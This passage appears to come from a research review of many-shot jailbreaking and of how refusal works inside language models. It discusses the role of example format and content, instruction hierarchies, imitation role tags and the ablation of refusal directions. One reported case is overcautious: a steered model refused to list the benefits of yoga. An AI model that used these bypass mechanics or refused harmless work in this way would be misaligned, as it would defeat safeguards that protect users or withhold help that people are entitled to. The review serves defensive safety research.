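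A model may also still recognize harm while complying with a harmful request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message partway through harmful answers. The model's activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless content much more clearly than its activations at the answer's own tokens, and increasingly so further into the answer. In a chat, the same opening tokens come right before the model's next reply. If they have the same effect after a hundred demonstrations, the model complies even though it recognizes the harm when it starts to answer.

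### Why a model might trust the assistant's text

According to Ackerman and Panickssery, a model in training never sees a system message that tells it to do something bad, so it learns to treat system messages as authoritative. The assistant messages it sees also normally show acceptable behaviour, so it would gain little from treating them with suspicion.

This doesn't require the model to treat the text as its own. Much of the assistant text in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from other models, such as GPT-4.1. The assistant messages are mostly alike in being good responses to imitate. The premise is therefore more plausible if it is about how good the text is than if it is about who wrote it.

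One experiment bears directly on this view. A company that hosts a model can strip role tags from user input, so an attacker can only use imitation tags. Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama 3.1 8B with examples marked by imitation tags. At the longest prompts they used, which had 28 or 48 examples depending on the dataset, switching to imitation tags was enough to eliminate inappropriate answers on three of four datasets.

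That could be because the model trusts text under the real assistant tag, or because it copies patterns. Real tags make the examples look more like the exchange the model is about to continue, so a model that copies patterns would respond more strongly to them even if it didn't trust the tag.

### Ranking commands

Developers do train models to give some text less weight. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, proposes that a model should follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank text from tools such as web search. The paper compares models without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the original three levels to five.

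The hierarchy ranks commands, but a demonstration may contain no conflicting command. Suppose a system message forbids insults. If the user writes "Ignore that rule and call me a jerk", two commands conflict and the model should follow the system message. Now suppose the prompt shows a hundred innocent questions, each followed by an insult from the assistant, and ends with another innocent question. Nobody has asked for an insult, so there is no command for the system message to override. The system message still applies, so the model should answer politely, but training on conflicts between commands provides little practice for this case.

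A harmful final request conflicts with the rule equally whether or not the examples are there, so the hierarchy doesn't specify how the model should treat the examples.

Models also follow the hierarchy poorly where it does apply. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on prompts with conflicting instructions, and ranks conversation history below the user's current message. In one task, the system message sets formatting rules and the conversation includes an earlier turn. The six models in the main results scored between 84% and 88% when a single message contained all the instructions and nothing conflicted, but between 21% and 60% when there were conflicts in the conversation.

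All six scored even lower, at 11% to 50%, in a single-turn version where the user's message contradicted the system message. Adding an earlier exchange therefore didn't make conflicts harder to resolve. But one exchange is far fewer than a hundred, and it contains both a command and a reply, so we can't tell from the scores how much the reply influenced the models as an example.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated a command's role from its position. They scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, changing how the instructions reached the model but not their wording. The first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A policy in the opening system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions on every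 Qwen model. On OpenAI's open gpt-oss models it won most of them, excluding replies in which the model took no action.

In tasks that involved choosing tools or writing files, a policy in the system message (or gpt-oss's equivalent) prevailed less often than the same text in a labelled user message, on every model. If role labels protect explicit commands this weakly, they probably won't protect a model from examples, which may also sit closer to the final request. The study's instructions came from operators, configuration files, users, tools and saved notes, so it didn't test the influence of earlier assistant replies.

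### What changed during training

Comparing one model at several stages of training gives a closer look at what each stage adds. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, did this with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. Their prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, plus varying numbers of examples in which it helped with harmless ones. They then asked a new harmful question, drawn from a pool of 1,404, and fitted the compliance rate $P$ with

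$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1),$$

where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A positive $\beta_2$ means that examples of ordinary helpfulness make the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

| Training stage | $\beta_2$ | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Yes |
| After preference optimization (DPO) | −0.011 | No |
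| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 | No |

With natural logarithms, the first coefficient means that 32 harmless examples multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4, which would raise a 50% compliance rate to 58%. The effect disappeared after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning apparently had not separated refusal from general helpfulness, so a run of helpful answers made the model less likely to refuse.

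Dai and Patel can't tell from their comparison whether Olmo 3's multi-turn conversations deserve the credit. The conversations are a plausible cause because they first appear at the preference stage and include runs of separate questions and answers, but that stage also introduced a new training method and many other preference pairs. Dai and Patel also had only one family of models to study, because few developers release the intermediate versions.

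Preference training with DPO made refusals less sensitive to harmless examples, but harmful examples still raised compliance in the finished model. DPO also made the model slightly less safe overall. On Olmo 3's own safety tests, the model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* likewise found that DPO weakened Olmo 3 on HarmBench and another safety benchmark.

Adding harmless exchanges did not raise the finished model's compliance, as it should have if long conversations weakened refusals simply because safety data rarely contain them. Any remaining gap in the data must concern examples of harmful compliance in particular.

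The effect of the reinforcement learning stage is also hard to explain on this account. The stage further lowered compliance on prompts with 32 harmful examples, yet *Olmo 3* describes its training data as general chat, mathematics and code. Some of the chat prompts may have been harmful requests, but the stage had no dedicated safety data, so resistance to harmful examples can evidently improve without training aimed at them.

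GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of the gpt-oss models, was the most resistant of the four finished models that Dai and Patel tested. Its compliance rate stayed low with up to 128 examples. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist long runs of harmful examples, but this is a guess based on its behaviour.

GPT-OSS-20B is trained to rank instructions and always reasons before answering, and both might have helped it resist the demonstrations. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the resistance, because Dai and Patel generated the compliant answers with a copy of the same model whose refusals had been removed. If text influenced models more when it resembled their own, these answers should have been especially effective. A fair test of targeted training would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received it. Ackerman and Panickssery did this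 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the training made a large difference.

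## Is it the format or the content of the examples that carries over?

In a harmful demonstration, an assistant answers a question it should refuse, and the exchange follows a particular layout. Explanations differ on what carries over to the next request: the layout, the pattern of answering questions, or the pattern of answering questions that should be refused.

If the model copies surface patterns, harmless examples should raise compliance with harmful requests nearly as much as harmful ones do, since both show a question followed by a helpful answer in the same layout. Min and colleagues' finding that layout mattered more than correct labels in classification tasks suggests copying. If the model infers who is speaking, harmless examples should have no effect or lower compliance. An assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that grants them will both explain how to cook rice, so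 the answer has a likelihood ratio near one. If the assistant that grants harmful requests gives ordinary friendly help less often, the ratio drops below one, and each harmless answer becomes evidence against compliance.

If demonstrations work because safety training left them out, length alone might also weaken refusals, since a very long prompt is unlike ordinary safety data whatever it contains. In that case, even meaningless filler should work.

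### Harmless examples of compliance

Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the number of compliant examples matters, whatever the requests were about. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful examples matter. Under the joint-count hypothesis, harmful and harmless examples both matter, but not equally, and the harmless ones could either raise or lower compliance.

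To test whether only the total number of examples matters, the researchers held that total constant, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. They tested each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random selections of examples. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, so the total was not all that mattered, and these models were not just learning to answer everything. GPT-OSS's compliance hardly changed, although the small differences were statistically significant in the longest prompts.

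They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. In their regression, 32 harmless examples multiply the odds of compliance by about 0.54 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, which would lower a 50% compliance rate to 35% and 33%, respectively. The final OLMo model showed no clear effect, though the version from before preference training had become more compliant. In GPT-OSS, the odds rose by about 12%, a tiny change for a model that complied only 10.3% of the time without examples.

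In these prompts the harmless examples came first and the harmful ones last, so adding harmless examples made the prompt longer without moving the harmful ones further from the final question. Distance therefore can't explain the drop in Llama and Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. The inference view predicts this if the likelihood ratio is below one.

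The copying view can also explain the drop. In the simplified model with one averaging attention head, harmless examples take attention away from harmful ones and pull the average towards ordinary help. But then the drop should happen in every model, and it didn't happen in OLMo. Neither view predicts which models will show the effect.

Another test, by Dai and Patel, is harder to explain as surface copying. They rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a request for instructions on building a weapon became one about building a PC. Llama, OLMo and Gemma clearly distinguished the two sets, whereas an attention head that matched requests by their phrasing would have treated them much the same. The overall pattern was the same with harmless requests from general chat and with harmless requests that sound risky. The match must therefore depend on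 whether the request is harmful, and a copying circuit could use that information only if other parts of the network had already computed it.

### The examples nearest the question

Dai and Patel also rearranged prompts with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the test request, and lowest when they came first or in the middle. The difference was about 19 percentage points in Llama, 13 in OLMo and 35 in Gemma, but only a point or two in GPT-OSS.

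Order still mattered a lot for Gemma when few of the examples were harmful. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other arrangements. It complied 22.4% of the time with no examples, so in some positions the 16 harmful examples had almost no effect.

If the model simply accumulated evidence, the order of the examples wouldn't matter. The inference view could still explain an order effect by allowing for a speaker who changes partway through, which would make recent text a better guide to the next answer. A copying circuit that favours nearby text explains the result more directly.

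Putting the harmful examples first worked about as badly as putting them in the middle, where only 16 harmless examples separated them from the question. This suggests the last 16 or so examples had most of the influence. But Claude 2.0 was still becoming more compliant between 128 and 205 examples, whereas hundreds of examples would work no better than a couple of dozen if the most recent ones dominated in every prompt. Claude 2.0 may have used long prompts differently, or recent examples may dominate only when the examples conflict.

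### Copying an opening while refusing

The clearest test of format imitation uses a feature of the answers that is unrelated to harm. Dai and Patel began every example answer with "Answer:" and counted how often the model's response began the same way. In a second version, every example answer began with a short phrase agreeing to help.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Llama used the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so it could copy the examples' format without complying. Llama even began 51.5% of its refusals with the agreeable phrase, an offer to help.

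Gemma did the reverse. It copied the neutral opening less than 3% of the time, but its compliance rose 34 to 42 points above its rate without examples, depending on what share of the examples were harmful. Since a model can do either one without the other, compliance isn't merely a by-product of format imitation.

The count of openings among refusals shows copying and refusal in the same response. This makes it better evidence that copying and compliance are independent than the result Dai and Patel consider their strongest. In that result, when a quarter of 64 examples were harmful, Llama's compliance fell 10.5 points below its rate without examples, while the model still copied the neutral opening 86% to 92% of the time. But they measured compliance on prompts whose examples had no fixed opening, so the two figures describe different prompts.

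"Answer:" is also about the easiest format to combine with a refusal. Declining would be harder to fit into a learned format of ten numbered steps, so format and content might be harder to separate when the format shapes the whole response.

Gemma used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant responses and 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel infer that once Gemma decides to refuse, it drops the format it learned from the examples. But the same figures could arise if the phrase came first and led to compliance. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when they supplied the start of a harmful answer, which made the model likely to complete it.

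### Changing the labels

Anil and colleagues took the innocent questions with insulting answers and varied the format of the whole conversation. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept of the power law substantially but hardly affected its slope.

If the curve has no floor, moving its starting height from $C$ to $C'$ multiplies the number of examples needed to reach any given negative log-likelihood by

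$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If the exponent were 0.1, a number invented for illustration, an attack with a 5% higher starting value would need about 1.6 times as many examples. In that case, the format affects how many examples an attack needs, but additional examples keep helping at the same rate.

The unfamiliar labels appeared to make the examples more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest that the labels made the prompt less like the data used in safety training. This result fits poorly with the idea that demonstrations work because models trust text under the assistant's tag. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment with imitation tags supports that idea, but the two experiments used different models and measures, so the effect of labels may not be general.

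Models can learn new labels quickly. Anil and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations at the user and assistant tags over 1,000 conversations. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label came to resemble those at the tag it had replaced. This happened even when the assistant, unusually, spoke first. Models therefore need only a few examples to learn the layout, but can need dozens or hundreds before they comply with harmful requests.

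Negative log-likelihood, however, mixes format with content. A fixed answer becomes more probable when the model learns its style and layout, even if the model would still refuse. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that adding examples steadily lowered the negative log-likelihood in Llama 3.1 8B, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. The slope that Anil and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect how fast Claude 2.0 learned to sound like the examples. This matters less for insults, because most of an insult's content is its tone.

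### Changing the topic

The topic experiments on Claude 2.0 seem to be good evidence that the content carries over. All the prompts used the same labels and showed an assistant complying, but discrimination examples failed on deception requests while a varied mix of examples succeeded.

The inference view offers a natural explanation. A hundred prejudiced answers could come from an assistant that is prejudiced but otherwise careful, whereas harmful answers on many subjects suggest an assistant that will answer anything.

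But the format may not have been constant. In the sample answers that Anil and colleagues print, the one on discrimination is an essay arguing for a prejudice, while those in the other three categories are numbered lists of steps. If these samples are typical, the discrimination examples differed from a deception answer in layout as well as topic, while the mixed set included many numbered lists like a deception answer. Format imitation could then explain part of the result. A better test would use the same format for every category, either essays or lists.

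Kim and colleagues found that topic had little effect in their tests on open models, where prompts about one kind of harm worked about as well as prompts covering many. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues because the examples came from different sources. Kim and colleagues used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model that had no harmlessness training.

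### Length as a rival cause

Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the prompt matters more than anything in the examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples of different lengths. Success followed the length of the prompt more closely than the number of examples, but it peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

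Harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, most clearly in the Llama models. Ordinary essays and placeholder Latin could also match or outperform harmful examples. If filler with no compliant answers can bypass safety training, neither copying nor inference about a compliant speaker is necessary.

However, all of these comparisons began with an instruction telling the model to drop its safeguards. When the instruction was ordinary, the models largely resisted harmful examples, though they complied more often near the maximum length. The experiments therefore show that filler can help a hostile instruction succeed, but not that a long prompt alone makes a model comply. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) also cautions that filler related to a harmful request could itself make refusal more likely.

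Kim and colleagues also repeated a single example many times, which could help distinguish copying from inference. In the Llama models, repeating one harmful example bypassed safety training more effectively than using many different ones. But repeating a harmless example also worked, so the result doesn't support copying over inference.

Prompt length can't explain what Dai and Patel found. When the number of examples was fixed, their prompts were about the same length, yet compliance changed greatly with the share of harmful examples. Adding harmless examples made the prompts longer and lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma. Their prompts were shorter than the longest ones Kim and colleagues used (128 examples of at most 2,000 characters come to at most about 64,000 tokens), so they could have missed an effect that appears only near a model's maximum context length.

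Harmless examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's compliance in one study and helped the attack in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is the hostile instruction. Meta trained Llama 3 to behave safely after runs of unsafe demonstrations, so harmful examples might make the model more likely to refuse such an instruction, while harmless filler would not. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't had that training, was more vulnerable with harmful examples than with harmless ones. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the filler tests without the instruction would be a simple way to check it.

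### From bad advice to bad behaviour

The content of examples can also carry over to harmless questions. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Afonin and colleagues reported that examples of such behaviour in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. They attribute it to a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

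*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the prompt causes misaligned answers. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 varied questions. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, 30.6% of Gemini's responses were misaligned after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports ones. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%.

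The effect was nearly as large on 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off friends and family back home if it had seen the advice as demonstrations. If it had seen the same advice as excerpts, it suggested learning some basic phrases and building a community.

They then changed the presentation in smaller steps, keeping the financial advice the same.

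| How the prompt presented the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |

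The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the answers were labelled as bad examples or somebody else's cases. Documents containing bad advice had a large effect when Gemini was instructed to imitate them, but the same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the advice was safe and of the same length. Misaligned answers therefore required both bad content and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue. The layout mattered mainly because it can supply that reason.

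The copying view does not easily explain this, because an induction head has no obvious way to stop matching when the examples are labelled as negative. The inference view explains it easily, since the label changes what can be inferred about the assistant from the answers. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also explain much of the pattern. A model that treats demonstrations as an implied request to continue in the same way would behave just like this.

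The effect is far from universal. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, with 10.9% misaligned answers after financial demonstrations, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. But those three had only 32 responses per condition, and a model with a true rate of 9% would give no misaligned answers in 32 responses about one time in twenty. In several open Qwen and Mistral models, demonstrations had no consistent advantage over documents, even with 128 examples.

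Gemini also gave fewer misaligned answers when it saw more examples. The rate fell from about 40% after two to eight financial demonstrations to 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common. Adding examples had the opposite effect on harmful requests in Claude 2.0. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for the Gemini test, so the result could be due to those particular examples.

The effects of fine-tuning on bad examples may spread differently from the effects of showing them in a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more harmful answers to prompts that were more like the training data (the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75). With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the correlation averaged +0.43. However, the demonstrations were openly evil answers to general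 questions, and the distances appear to be measured from the insecure code, not from the demonstrations. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect of examples fades on questions that are less like them.

### How much format imitation explains

Dai and Patel compared compliance with and without the agreeable phrase at the start of the example answers. This comparison gives the most direct estimate of how much the format contributes.

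| Model | Refusals that began with the phrase | Effect of the phrase on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% to about 50% | Up 9 to 16 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15% to 18% | Up 9 to 16 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% to 0.1% | Down 19 to 23 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Near 0% | None |

In Llama, the format can contribute as much as the content. Without the phrase, a set of 64 examples, half of them harmful, raised compliance by only 7 points, and a set that was three-quarters harmful raised it by 17. But the phrase also has a meaning, since it commits the assistant to helping. Llama copied a neutral opening, which makes no such commitment, in most of its refusals. OLMo also seems to respond to the phrase, though it copied formats less often when refusing.

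Format imitation explains little of Gemma's compliance. If the opening phrase had been leading Gemma to comply, adding it to the examples should have raised compliance, but it lowered it. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt how it normally words a compliant answer. GPT-OSS resisted the demonstrations in every format, so it showed hardly any compliance to explain.

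The format affected how many examples were needed with Claude 2.0. The topic results support the content explanation only if answers in different categories had similar layouts. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the question-and-answer layout alone had almost no effect, so copying the format explains very little of the model's misaligned behaviour.

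## Where examples and instructions act inside the network

The experiments on format and content changed the prompt and measured the answer. Other researchers look inside the network to find out whether examples and instructions affect a model's behaviour by the same route. If they do, safety training that stops one should also do much to stop the other; otherwise, training could affect one route and leave the other much as it was after pretraining. The inference view suggests a common route, because on that view both are evidence about the same hidden property of a text. On the copying view, examples have a separate route.

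### Extracting a function vector

The main tool for finding where examples and instructions act inside a network is the function vector, a direction built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small set of heads supplies these vectors in GPT-J and other large models, as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) recounts.

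Davidson and colleagues set out the procedure. For the task of naming a country's capital, it goes like this:

1. Give the model many prompts with worked examples, such as Japan–Tokyo, and keep those it answers correctly. Record the output of each attention head $h$ at the last token and average it over the prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_h$.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago. The examples no longer show the task.
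3. In a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}, h \text{ set to } \bar{a}_h) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

4. Take the heads with the largest effects across many tasks (Davidson and colleagues took 20) and add up their averages for this task. The sum is the function vector.

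To test the vector, researchers add it about a third of the way through the network while the model reads a prompt with no useful examples. If the model now responds to "Egypt" alone with "Cairo", the vector has supplied the task. The vector can't just be supplying the answer, because it is an average over many countries.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. They replaced the worked examples with short instructions that a larger Llama model had written, and the shuffled prompts with unrelated text, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task.

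### Mostly different heads

The method also works for instructions. On 50 simple tasks, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The researchers then compared the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt. Only 7 heads appeared on both lists in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

That overlap is small, but far larger than chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. The comparison probably also misses some of the overlap. The top instruction heads had much smaller effects than the top demonstration heads, which suggests that instructions work through many heads that each contribute a little. If so, a list of 20 leaves out more of the heads involved in following instructions than of those involved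 in learning from demonstrations.

Heads chosen for instructions still produced fairly useful vectors when given activations from examples, but heads chosen for examples did worse with activations from instructions. Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information.

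Training affected the two kinds of vector differently. Demonstration vectors worked in base models, and post-training appeared to leave the demonstration heads unchanged. Instruction vectors generally worked much better after post-training, although the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta distilled from larger models, was an exception. In OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

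The base models could already do the tasks, too. In three of them, adding an instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy nearly to the post-trained level. These models seem to have lacked a good way to get from an instruction to the task.

This might also apply to safety, because the same training stages teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse. Training on commands and pleas might mostly adjust the parts of the network that process them, while older heads, which safety training hardly changes, process examples. If so, demonstrations would get past safety training more reliably than arguments do. This would also fit Anil and colleagues' finding that further safety training shifted the start of the curve without flattening it.

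But the experiments don't show this. The tasks were simple mappings, such as a country to its capital, that the models had no reason to refuse, and none of the prompts contained an argument. Function vectors concern how a model works out *which* task to do, but a harmful request usually makes the task obvious, and the argument is about whether to do it. Arguments might not act through either set of heads. And a newer route isn't necessarily better guarded, because post-training also rewards a model for doing what users ask, which an argument can exploit.

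### A shared description of the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap using a different method. They translated each head's output into the words it makes more likely. For the capital-city task, some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task, like "cities", rather than the answer, "Tokyo". In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads responded to both instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues had found only 4 common heads out of 20 in that model.

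The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its ten most likely words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts of a given kind. The causal evidence is better. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs on prompts with instructions or examples, then inserted them, at increased strength, into prompts that gave no task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever kind of prompt the outputs came from, while outputs from a related task didn't have the same effect. The share of performance these heads accounted for ranged from about 10% on some tasks to 90% on others.

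The same study offers an explanation for why more examples help. As examples were added, more lexical task heads became active and their outputs grew stronger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or their strength rose with accuracy. If this holds for harmful requests, adding examples strengthens a representation that a well-worded instruction can also activate, so examples rely less on a separate mechanism than the comparison of function vectors suggests.

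The two results can both be right, because the methods select different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that have the largest causal effects on a task to the heads whose representation of a concept stays the same when the prompt's format changes. The top 20 of each had almost no heads in common. Function vectors use the first kind, so they are poorly suited to finding what instructions and examples share. Even a shared head may have different effects, since the same head can support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another, according to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026).

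Instructions and examples probably act through mostly different attention heads at first and converge later. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads common to both tended to sit in later layers, where their activations were also more alike.

### One sentence against an instruction

If instructions and examples converge, each should be able to change the other's effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. For each of the 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, they told the model to interpret one word as the other, added a sentence that used one of the two words, and measured how the model completed a new sentence.

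Given only an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the model tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across all pairs, the probability of the substituted word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. The extra sentence had little effect alone but interacted strongly with the instruction.

| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Effect on the instruction |
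|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

Simple priming, in which a word becomes more likely because it has just appeared, could contribute to both reversals, but it can't explain the last row, where "mouse" became less likely after it appeared.

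One sentence of usage can therefore outweigh an explicit instruction, at least in this model and for a rule that only the instruction supports. Refusals are different because training also supports them, in addition to any instruction in the prompt. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the network the instruction and the sentence interact.

### The refusal direction

Whichever route a prompt takes, a harmful answer also requires that the model not refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusing depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, at the tokens that follow the user's message:

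$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless}).$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept whichever controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, they removed it from every activation $x$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made refusals much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

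Later work qualifies the idea of a single refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which steering against the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model lacks an ability or needs more information. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every sort, including unnecessary ones.

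Arditi and colleagues found that, with the refusal direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system message, but to only 22.6% with its standard system message, which contains safety guidelines. Written instructions may therefore produce refusals partly through a mechanism that doesn't depend on this direction. But Qwen models showed no such protection, and further tests suggested that the wording of the system message didn't fully explain the difference.

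### Recognizing harm and refusing

Because Arditi and colleagues built their direction from harmful and harmless requests, it could represent harmfulness rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining activations at two different tokens. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

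To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

This seems to show that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm, but "No" is also the sort of word that begins a refusal. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. In their conference slides, adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was to make a bomb, which supports this reading. The test is good evidence that the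 directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment.

A persuasive argument might make a request seem harmless to the model, or it might reduce refusal while the model's activations still register harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had worked. In Qwen2, it flagged 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Most of these arguments apparently succeeded even though the model still registered the harm, so they seem to work less by changing its judgment, and more like demonstrations, than one might expect.

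The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it in five model families, but in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged only in later layers. In those layers, some framings that got harmful answers weakened the refusal signal and others weakened the harmfulness signal, so results for one kind of argument may not hold for another.

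### How examples move a request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined how demonstrations affect the same kind of representation. They mapped activations for individual harmful and harmless prompts onto two dimensions, and the two groups formed distinct regions. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activations at the last token. With one example, the request stayed in the harmful region. It moved closer to the harmless region as the number of examples increased, and with 16 it lay entirely on the harmless side. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

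Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt reflect the model's coming decision rather than the harmfulness of the request. The drift at that token might therefore show only that the model is getting ready to comply, which we already know from its answers, and not that examples make it represent a harmful request as harmless. Measuring activations at the last token of the request as well would help to tell these explanations apart.

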